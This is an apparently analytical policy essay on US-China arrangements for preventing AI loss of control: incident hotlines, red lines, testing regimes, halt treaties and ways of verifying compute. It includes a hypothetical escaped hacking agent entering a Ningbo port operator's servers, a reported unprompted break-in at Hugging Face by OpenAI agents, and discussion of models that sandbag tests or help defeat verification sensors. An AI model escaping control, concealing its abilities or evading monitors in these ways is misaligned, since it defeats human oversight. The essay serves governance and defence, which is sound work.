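None of the outcomes belongs in the last class. The Lima statement is the firmest on substance, since its meaning is fairly clear and both countries' leaders endorsed it. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more weapons, but neither government could hold the other to it without an agreed text. "Minimum guardrails" could become a norm or even a commitment if the two governments ever define them.

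The weaker kinds of agreement can still be useful. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, each needs evidence that the other keeps its word, and keeping a small promise is an easy way to provide some. Beijing would learn more about American intentions from a prompt and honest warning about an escaped AI agent than from a speech about responsible AI.

So far, the two governments have given each other few chances to show that they keep their promises. They could argue for years about whether one of them had broken a promise to exchange views or to keep people involved. The clearest test in these texts is the date of the next exchange, November 2026, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether officials held it then.

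## What rules on loss of control could they adopt?

Researchers, former officials and AI companies have proposed rules that go well beyond a dialogue and a warning line. The mildest would let each government act alone and exchange information with the other. The strictest would stop both countries from training more powerful models, possibly for decades. Stricter rules would do more to prevent a loss of control, but each country would have to give up more without being sure its rival had done the same.

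### Acting in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel". Each government would test and regulate its own developers because it thought this made its own country safer, whatever the other government did. Officials would also meet to share what they had learned about new dangers and how to detect them, but neither government would have any obligations to the other.

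The two countries can learn from each other. Americans have studied the safety of frontier models for longer. Chinese regulators have spent four years making companies register and test their models, and Sheehan thinks they have done this without slowing innovation much.

Some of this knowledge could be misused, because testing whether a model can evade its operators also gives clues about how to build one that can. Sheehan would share a technique if it improved safety far more than capability, such as one that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that exactly, so officials would have to rely on judgment.

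The talks could also make each side less likely to assume the worst. Sheehan does not expect Americans to take a Chinese official's word that Beijing is working on a risk, but a few hours of technical discussion would show whether the Chinese team had thought hard about it. This would mainly help with loss of control, though it might also slightly ease the fear of a power imbalance, since a government that sees its rival testing carefully has less reason to think that rival is racing ahead recklessly.

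Under parallel action, each government decides alone, so it will tend to choose precautions that barely slow it down. It may test models for a week but refuse a three-month delay that would use up most of its lead. Sheehan admits that the approach may prove insufficient, and says that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. The lack of an alternative is a good reason to start with parallel action, but it does not explain how the two countries would ever move on to precautions that slow them down more.

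Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, adopt Sheehan's idea and suggest an agenda. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to discuss a few risks, beginning with AI that helps people launch cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would compare how they test models before release and keep models inside a safe environment. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and Beijing's support for open-weight models would stay off the agenda.

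MacCarthy and Schonander argue against treating the talks as arms control. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, but MacCarthy and Schonander think neither side should make its safety work depend on a concession from the other. They point to the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that people should make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted this, so diplomats only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

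That example also shows how little this method can achieve. The two governments could easily agree on the statement because neither wanted to let AI make the launch decision, but both want more powerful AI.

For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for talks between the two governments on feasibility and value. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and the other six came from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work. The former officials gave only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of productive talks. The topics that rated highest on feasibility and value combined were nuclear risk, weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors.

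Loss of control is not among the top choices in Kimmel's poll of experts. Kimmel found the experts through personal contacts and referrals, so the poll is weak evidence, but its results fit what Bessent and Xi have emphasized. Governments find it easier to cooperate against terrorists than to work together on possible faults in their own companies' products.

### Warning each other about incidents

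An incident channel asks more of a government, which would have to admit an embarrassing failure while it was still happening.

The usual precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, describes how Soviet diplomats in Washington once had to hand urgent messages to a telegraph runner. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled praying that the man would not stop on the way. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments set up a direct line, which they used dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. In 1971 they also agreed to warn each other of nuclear weapons accidents and planned missile launches.

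Ruhl would like an AI version of the 1971 agreement. The new agreement could also require each country to announce major training runs and new military AI systems. Those clauses would be much harder to accept, because a rival could use news of a training run to estimate roughly how far ahead the other country was about to be.

The record of crisis calls between Washington and Beijing is discouraging. Their leaders have had a direct line since 1998 and their militaries since 2008. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. In 2023, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defense secretary about a spy balloon. The military line also requires 48 hours' notice. In that time, one escaped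 AI agent would become 256 if it and each of its copies replicated every six hours.

The military line has sometimes helped, though. American officials reportedly used it in 2020 to reassure the Chinese military, which feared a surprise attack.

Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think civilian agencies would be less likely than the militaries to stop answering the line. The State Department could run the American end with CAISI, and the Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials would exchange technical facts and leave arguments about blame to others. They would also send routine messages between emergencies to keep the line in use. Participation would be voluntary, which makes the promise weak but gives each side less reason to demand something in return.

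*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes to build the channel into a standing forum, like the one in which the two militaries discuss encounters at sea and in the air. Its members would agree on definitions, share information routinely and review each incident afterwards.

In September 2026, the two governments discussed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Officials would need a more precise rule in an emergency.

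### A sample notice

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. An escaped agent in a foreign network might not meet this definition until it had done some damage. A warning is most useful before then, so the threshold for reporting an escaped agent needs to be lower. The deadlines below are illustrative.

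| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer has reason to think that an AI system outside its control has reached a network in the other country. Nobody has to prove harm. |
| Developer's deadline | Tell its own government within 2 hours. |
| Government's deadline | Send the first notice within another 4 hours, even if many answers are "unknown". |
| Contents | When and how the system got out, what it has reached, what it seems to be doing, how to recognize it, and what the developer has done to stop it. |
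| Left out | Model weights, training methods and arguments about blame. |
| Recipient's part | Confirm receipt within 1 hour, preserve the evidence, and hold off on retaliation while updates keep arriving. |
| Follow-up | An update every 12 hours until both sides think the system is gone, then a joint review within 30 days. |

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills. The agent gets out at 1 a.m. and enters the computers of a port operator in Ningbo. An engineer notices the traffic to China at 9 a.m., which starts the clock. The company must tell the US government by 11 a.m., and the notice must reach Beijing by 3 p.m. It might read:

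> An AI agent left a closed test at about 1:00 and entered a port operator's server in Ningbo at about 1:40. It was still active at 14:00. It is probably looking for answers to a hacking test. We do not know whether it has copied itself. We have attached the addresses and stolen login it used. The developer has stopped the test and cancelled the agent's accounts. We ask that you disconnect the server and keep its records. We will send the next update at 3:00.

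The attachment is the most valuable part. Chinese engineers could compare the addresses with their own records and use the stolen login to find other computers the agent had entered. The attachment would also make the warning easier to believe, because a government using the channel to disguise an attack would have to give away some of its own means of entry. It could still hold others back, so the Chinese engineers would need to keep looking.

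The two governments would probably argue most over whether to reveal how the agent got in. If it used an unknown flaw in common software, the port could not protect itself without learning about the flaw, but American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep the flaw secret for their own use. A useful agreement would require the sender to reveal any flaw the agent had used in the recipient's country. Washington would then want to alert the software's maker at the same time, because Beijing could use the flaw against unpatched American computers.

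Governments might stop using the channel in a crisis, when they need it most, and no wording can prevent that. But the sender would have a selfish reason to use it. If Chinese investigators found an American AI agent in a port's computers and had received no warning, they might conclude that the United States had attacked. Even an unanswered notice would leave a record that the sender had tried to help.

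A notice can limit the damage from a loss of control and reduce the chance that a government mistakes an accident for an attack. It does little to prevent an AI from escaping, and nothing to stop one country from using superintelligence to dominate the other.

### Red lines

A red line is something that a government promises never to allow. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five for AI in Beijing in March 2024. According to the scientists, no AI system should:

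- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm; or
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

A government that adopted these lines would have to stop its companies from building or releasing a system that crossed them. Most of the lines concern loss of control, but the one about weapons mainly concerns misuse. The rule about self-improvement doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because it only requires human approval and help, which a company in a hurry could supply.

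The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard such lines are to apply. OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to, but OpenAI said no customer data was compromised. Whether the agents crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on what counts as "similar harm".

Kimmel gives an earlier example of the same problem, a 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets through hacking with the intent of helping their own companies. It did not last, and was unenforceable because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. An AI rule would work better if it named something engineers can observe, such as an AI system logging in to an outside computer without permission. Such a rule would also catch harmless mistakes, so a sensible first response would be a report and a pause instead of a penalty.

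Paul Triolo, who doubts that Beijing has thought through the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, has suggested that the two governments agree on red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too ambitious for the next stage of the talks, and would consider red lines only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

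Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed that the two governments start by defining a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require them to slow development. The phrase came from Chinese state television, which had said that any discussion must separate real threats from ordinary technological competition. The Center also called for an emergency line, a working group on slowing down, and a joint statement from Trump and Xi on loss of control. In September, the two governments agreed to set up the line and keep talking, but did not adopt the other proposals.

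The Center also asked both countries to publish their latest research on control and on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. It argues that the United States could benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers might use the methods in open-weight models that Americans also run. Publishing requires very little trust, but it would do less to slow a race and could even encourage one by making powerful models seem safer to build.

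Agreeing on what counts as a "genuine threat" would be harder. Washington might want the term to cover powerful open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, while Beijing might want it to cover Anthropic's Mythos. Each would then have a security reason for restricting the other's products. Chinese state television said the United States must first show that any rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center replies that several US states are already investigating OpenAI, and that an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

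The Center would start with a narrow definition and expand it over time. Agents that escape and resist shutdown would be a good first case to include, since no company is trying to sell them.

### Tests before deployment

The two countries could go further and agree on a common set of tests that each government would make its companies run before deploying a powerful model. Each government would hold back any model that failed. In November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

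Neither government has an office that could easily run such a scheme. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. In the United States, CAISI knows how to test models but cannot block their release, while the security agencies have more power but less experience with testing. In China, many ministries have a role in AI, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models.

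The American system also depends on cooperation from companies. In a June 2026 order, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, but did not require it. The benchmark is classified and mainly concerns cyberattacks. Washington could hardly ask Beijing to use a test it refused to show Chinese officials.

Asia Society expects the two countries to spend at least a year or two building technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow safety measures. It thinks they could begin with cybersecurity and biological weapons, and includes loss of control only in its most optimistic scenario.

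If both countries observed a 30-day wait, the gap between them would not change. If only the United States waited, it would lose about a quarter of a four-month lead. A government might therefore accept such a delay in an agreement but refuse it as a parallel measure adopted without one.

A rule about deployment could still miss the most dangerous moment, which may come before a model is released. OpenAI had never released the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and the agents escaped during a test. To prevent a similar escape, the rule would have to apply before a company gave a new model access to the internet or let it work unsupervised on the company's own computers.

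Models that recognize a test may also behave better during it. Testers can partly address this by testing the safeguards too, telling the model to escape and seeing whether it can. But a model that hid its abilities could still make weak safeguards look strong.

### A conditional treaty

All the rules so far would let companies keep building more capable models as long as they took enough care. Other proposals would limit how capable the models could become.

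In 2025, an essay in the South China Morning Post called for a conditional AI safety treaty. Trump and Xi would agree in advance that nobody may develop unsafe AI, but the limits would take effect only when models came close to being able to threaten the whole world. A network of AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would decide when models had reached that point. Governments would use their control over computing power to make companies cooperate. Both countries would follow the same rules, which would replace America's one-sided chip controls.

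The treaty mainly targets loss of control, though equal rules on chips would also address a Chinese complaint. A major advantage is that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive could still sign it. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years would lose almost nothing until then, and someone who expects it in two would have a treaty ready.

But the institutes would have to notice the danger in time. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 100 on some test and the limits apply from 80. If each new model scores 5 points more than the last, the institutes will see several models between 80 and 100. But if one model jumps from 75 to 105, their first warning will come from a model that is already dangerous. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is a reason to take such jumps seriously, although broader measures of capability did not change as suddenly.

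The treaty's supporters could lower the trigger to 50, but that would restrict many safe models. Even then, the limits would take effect just as one country was getting close to superintelligence, when it would have the most to gain by disputing the test results.

### Perplexity as a limit

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets and to require safeguards before each step up in intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company's chief scientist had already suggested a way to measure the steps, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that all developers should report their models' perplexity.

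Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it gives the correct word a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so one falls whenever the other does:

*loss = average of −log(probability given to the correct next word)*

Developers might agree, for instance, not to train a model with a perplexity below 3 until they reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. The limit might then drop to 2.8.

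A limit like this could work early in a model's development, because developers can measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before they teach the model to write software or act as an agent. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the measurement has a drawback, because it shows competitors where a company stands. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing it anyway and called perplexity a good candidate for one of several tracking measures.

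On December 4, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits, because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and using it this way would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose two companies stop at a perplexity of 3, and one then spends ten times as much as the other on reinforcement learning. Its model might become much better at AI research, yet both models would score the same on the agreed measure. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cheat. A badly designed limit might therefore push companies from a fairly predictable kind of progress toward one that is harder to control.

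Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss, which partly answers Kaplan. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measuring the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. The first is closer to what people fear in an intelligence explosion, but two companies could easily count it differently.

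So far, only American companies have taken part in this exchange. If they alone accepted a limit, they could lose a lead of four to eight months while waiting for the first milestone. If Chinese companies accepted it too, the limit would reduce the danger of losing control and could also stop either country from pulling far ahead.

Chinese developers would first need to test their models on the same text as American developers, since some text is much easier to predict. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which it is unlikely to share with DeepSeek. The two countries would therefore need a new collection of text, probably in both Chinese and English, that no developer had been able to train on.

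### A halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to stop AI development well short of superintelligence and keep it there. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty limits the number of computing operations (FLOP) that developers may use.

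| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
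| Linking chips with more power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the 10²⁴ threshold. People could keep using those models but not make large changes to them.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full speed, the chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model quickly would need far more chips, which would be harder to hide.

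A limit on computing power would not hold for long by itself, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what had once required 10²⁴. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Scientists could still develop AI for particular tasks, such as diagnosing diseases. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the halt last.

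The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would track chips, review training runs and keep the list of approved methods. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Each country would need an agency to punish forbidden research.

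Other countries would have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. Members could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions and, if those failed, with stronger action to disrupt it. Such action would bring back some of the dangers of sabotage.

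The halt has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Development might then resume in a single project under worldwide monitoring. Under the draft, the council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw from the agreement.

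The halt is meant to prevent a loss of control, but while it lasted, it would also prevent either country from using superintelligence to dominate the other.

People would lose a great deal from a halt if the danger turned out to be small, since they might go without new medicines and other benefits for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent risk of extinction would justify it. That argument is strong for anyone who accepts the figure, but someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller could reasonably prefer tests and incident reports.

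Critics also doubt that Beijing would agree. Kimmel discusses a similar proposal called Plan A, which includes a pause in AI training by 2029. He warns that China may see such deals as a hidden way to contain it. China already appears to be building its nuclear arsenal toward parity instead of negotiating limits while its arsenal is smaller.

The MIRI draft gives Beijing some reason to be suspicious. The United States would lose its lead in training new models, but Chinese chipmakers would have to stop improving their chips while they were still behind. Washington could also veto sales of the equipment they needed to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough to sign in 2025. They would begin with transparency and other small steps, which would let Beijing judge American intentions before giving up anything important.

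Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because fewer than a dozen people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply depends on superintelligence being a realistic prospect. If it is not, the halt would give governments new surveillance powers for little benefit.

The draft may also be out of date. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They warned that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is now much closer to that point. A ban on large training runs would leave today's research agents running in data centers. To control their use,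 inspectors would have to tell an agent fixing a website from one inventing a better way to train AI.

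## How could each side check the other?

A government that signed a limit on AI would want to know where its rival's chips are, what they are computing, how capable the resulting models are, and whether the rival's developers ran their safety tests honestly. The honesty of the tests is the hardest of these to check, and the location of chips is the easiest, because chips are physical objects that come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity.

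*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, notes that states may be unable to reach an agreement unless they can tell whether others are keeping it. But they don't need certainty. In the middle case of the simple race game, a country should hold back if it is at least 60 percent sure that its rival will do the same, or 86 percent if it considers defeat as bad as losing control. Suppose the country starts out 50 percent sure, and its checks never accuse an honest rival. If the checks have a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat and find nothing, its confidence rises to 60 percent. For its confidence to reach 86 percent, the checks would need an 83 percent chance of catching a cheat.

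Several weak methods can together make cheating likely to be caught. Six independent methods that each had a 26 percent chance of catching a cheat would together have about an 84 percent chance. The combined chance would be much lower if a single trick, such as a secret data center, defeated most of them at once.

### Ten thousand chips for a month

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose a training run gets 40 percent of that. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, then perform:

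*10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations*

That is ten times the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty. The draft lets anyone link up to sixteen chips outside a monitored site, and sixteen chips at 40 percent use would need about five years to reach the limit.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 11 kilowatts |
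| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 70 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 700 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 7 megawatts |

A large training run is easier to police because it leaves more evidence. Someone has to buy thousands of chips, house them, cool them and hire people to keep them working. Sixteen chips use about as much power as a home car charger, but the Electric Power Research Institute expects a single frontier run to need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington.

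The difficult cases are in between. A cheat with 1,000 hidden chips could break the 10²⁴ limit in a month using less than a megawatt, which a factory or a large office building could easily disguise. With 10,000 chips, the cheat could break the limit before an inspector who needed a week to arrive got there.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Makers would report sales, owners would report transfers, and inspectors would periodically count the chips. A registry would work best for new chips, because few factories can make them. IFP wants the US Commerce Department to build one from the customer records of American chipmakers. This fairly modest step would cover few of the chips that China makes for itself.

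The registry would also miss chips bought before it began. Scher and colleagues insist on tracking these down, because otherwise the US and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. If a country had a million AI chips and the registry lost track of just 1 percent, the missing 10,000 could carry out the month-long run in the example.

The chips may also be in a third country. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that it rented in Thailand. If so, even a perfect count of the chips inside China would have missed them. A registry would also need the cooperation of Taiwan's chip plants. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty with Beijing, but Scher and colleagues suggest it could cooperate without signing one. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under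 a separate three-way agreement.

Today's satellites can spot a big data center under construction, since it needs a substation, cooling equipment and often its own power plant. Once it is running, their infrared cameras can pick up its waste heat. But satellite images can't show whether the building is serving a shopping site or training a forbidden model, and they are of little use for finding chips in an existing factory. Electricity records would narrow the search, but a cheating government would control its own country's records.

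A government has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and purchasing records to find what its rival has not declared. American agencies track nuclear material in support of international inspectors, and IFP recommends that they track large stocks of foreign chips in the same way. They can begin this work without the other side's consent. Outsiders can't judge how well the agencies would do, and an agency that found a secret site might be unable to prove it in public without exposing its source.

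Some secrets come out because an employee talks. Scher and colleagues would add whistleblower programs and interviews with researchers to the other checks. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their draft forbids. Suppose 500 people work on a secret project and each has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. If AI agents take over most of the work and only 50 people remain, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Automation would therefore make a secret project harder to discover as well as more dangerous.

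Those figures rest on the assumption that a whistleblower can report safely. A Chinese engineer who told Washington about a secret data center would risk prosecution as a spy, and so would an American who told Beijing. A joint body that could receive reports and protect whistleblowers would help, but nothing like it exists.

### Seeing what the chips compute

Once a government knows where the chips are, it can send inspectors. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would see the developer's code, its data and an estimate of the total computation before approving a medium-sized training run. During the run, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a halt if it saw worrying abilities.

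Governments could start inspections like these sooner than they could use methods that require new hardware. But an inspector who has read the code still needs a way to confirm that the chips are running only that code. Inspectors also see only the sites they can enter, so the draft provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites elsewhere, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. The AI treaty would need a similar rule instead of consensus, because a country with something to hide would be unlikely to agree to its own inspection.

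Engineers hope to replace some of these visits with equipment. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), twelve researchers from China and elsewhere divide the options into oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They caution that some options are more mature than others.

One kind of infrastructure is a security feature inside the chip. The chip would use a secret key, which its owner could not read, to sign a report about the program it was running. Nvidia's chips already have a version of this, called Confidential Computing, which protects customers' data. A treaty would need a much tougher version, because the chip's owner might be the one cheating, and could have a laboratory and plenty of time to take the chip apart. Scher and colleagues note that owners could also decline to update the software on older chips. China would also have to trust features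 designed in America. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

Another approach is to monitor the current that chips draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around a chip's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running a finished one (inference). A program learned to recognize idling and inference, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when the operator used one of five tricks to disguise it. When training alternated with permitted work, the program caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

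It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once. More seriously, if the operator secretly trains a model during the first recording, the program learns that training is normal and may miss it from then on without any sign of trouble. Someone the rival trusts would therefore have to supervise that recording.

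Inspectors could also rerun some of the computations. Devices on the network cables would record what goes into and out of the chips, and a trusted computer would rerun a random sample to see whether the outputs match. This is another reason large violations are easier to catch. If inspectors rerun 1 percent of all jobs, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one job from a forbidden project of 300 jobs, but only about a 10 percent chance if the project has ten.

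*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two trials from 2026. Amodo is building a system of this kind on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100s with monitoring equipment and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures too, which makes the trial more convincing than a demonstration by the inventor. Both trials are still far smaller than a frontier data center.

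Cryptography could make some of the reruns unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI. For now, they add an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Requiring proofs for a random 1 percent of answers would therefore nearly double the cost of running the model. A proof about one answer also doesn't show what the other chips in the building were doing.

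The cheapest option is to audit a company's own records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a method for this, in which a company would log each job's chip-hours, type of work, user and model. In the paper's example, research on making AI more capable takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a limit and 20 percent with one.

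Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method can't verify a slowdown because it is too easy to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be enough to distinguish 20 percent from 66, but not to verify a ban, because 6 percent of a million chips is 60,000. The audits also cover only the compute that auditors know about, and Lifland considers hiding compute the basic way to cheat on almost any such limit.

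### Where counting operations stops working

Chip counts are useful only while a dangerous model needs a lot of chips, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. After four more years of progress at the recent rate, sixteen chips could do in 22 days what would take them five years today. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the invention underlying today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. Inspectors might have no warning of the next such invention.

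A cheat could also spread a run over many small sites. Sixty sites with sixteen chips each would take about 30 days to reach 10²⁴ if the links between them were perfect. Real links would slow the run, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates. To hinder this, the draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they work on the same job or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second. It also limits the total memory in an unmonitored cluster, which makes it harder to train a big model there. But inspectors would have to find the sites before they could apply these rules.

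Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because most of the computing can go into generating the model's repeated attempts at a task, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers. A company could generate the attempts in a monitored data center, report the work as customer service, and update the model on a few chips elsewhere. Even a power sensor that is excellent at distinguishing ordinary training from inference might not detect this.

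A limit on training also doesn't cover the capabilities developers gain afterwards by giving a model more computing time per task or by running thousands of copies together. The tasks those copies are doing are much more sensitive information than their electricity use.

The kind of agreement the two sides can make depends on what they can verify. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between checking that chips only run approved models and checking that training stays within agreed limits. Many researchers now want to start with the first, which is easier. That is a sensible first step, but on its own it could only support a complete pause on training. An agreement that let some training continue would require the second kind of check.

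Advanced AI may also help a country cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that can withstand highly capable AI adversaries. A country with the best hacking models could use them to attack the sensors, and the other side would most need reliable sensors when that country was close to superintelligence.

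### Checking the model and its tests

The two governments care about what the model can do, and operations are only a proxy for that. The obvious alternative is to test the model, but a company could cheat by submitting a weaker version, training the model on the questions beforehand, reporting only the best results, or changing the model after it passed.

Proofs like FlashProve could help with the first and last of these by showing that the model in use is the one that took the test. If the rival's experts wrote the questions and kept them secret until the day of the test, the company could not train the model on them. An honest employee might reveal that the company had thrown away bad results. No existing tool reliably detects a model that recognizes a test and hides its abilities, and such a model might deceive the company as well.

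Divided authority would also complicate joint testing. Asia Society lists eight Chinese bodies with a stake in the question, including the state security ministry and the army. An American testing team might satisfy one of them and then find that another makes the final decision.

A model that nobody declares will never be given the test. This gap is bigger for AI than for medicines or aircraft, because a company can get a lot of use out of a model without selling it.

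### What inspectors could learn

Every check reveals something, and governments will be less willing to allow checks that reveal more. The most valuable secret is the model itself, and one with a trillion parameters can fit on a drive the size of a phone. The draft treaty would forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training site, but inspectors would still see the code and could remember a clever method.

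Military work also complicates inspection. If a commercial data center also runs software for the armed forces, a rival's inspector might learn which programs the military uses and how heavily it uses them. Governments could move military AI to separate buildings and exempt those from inspection, but a government that wanted to cheat could then do so in the exempt buildings.

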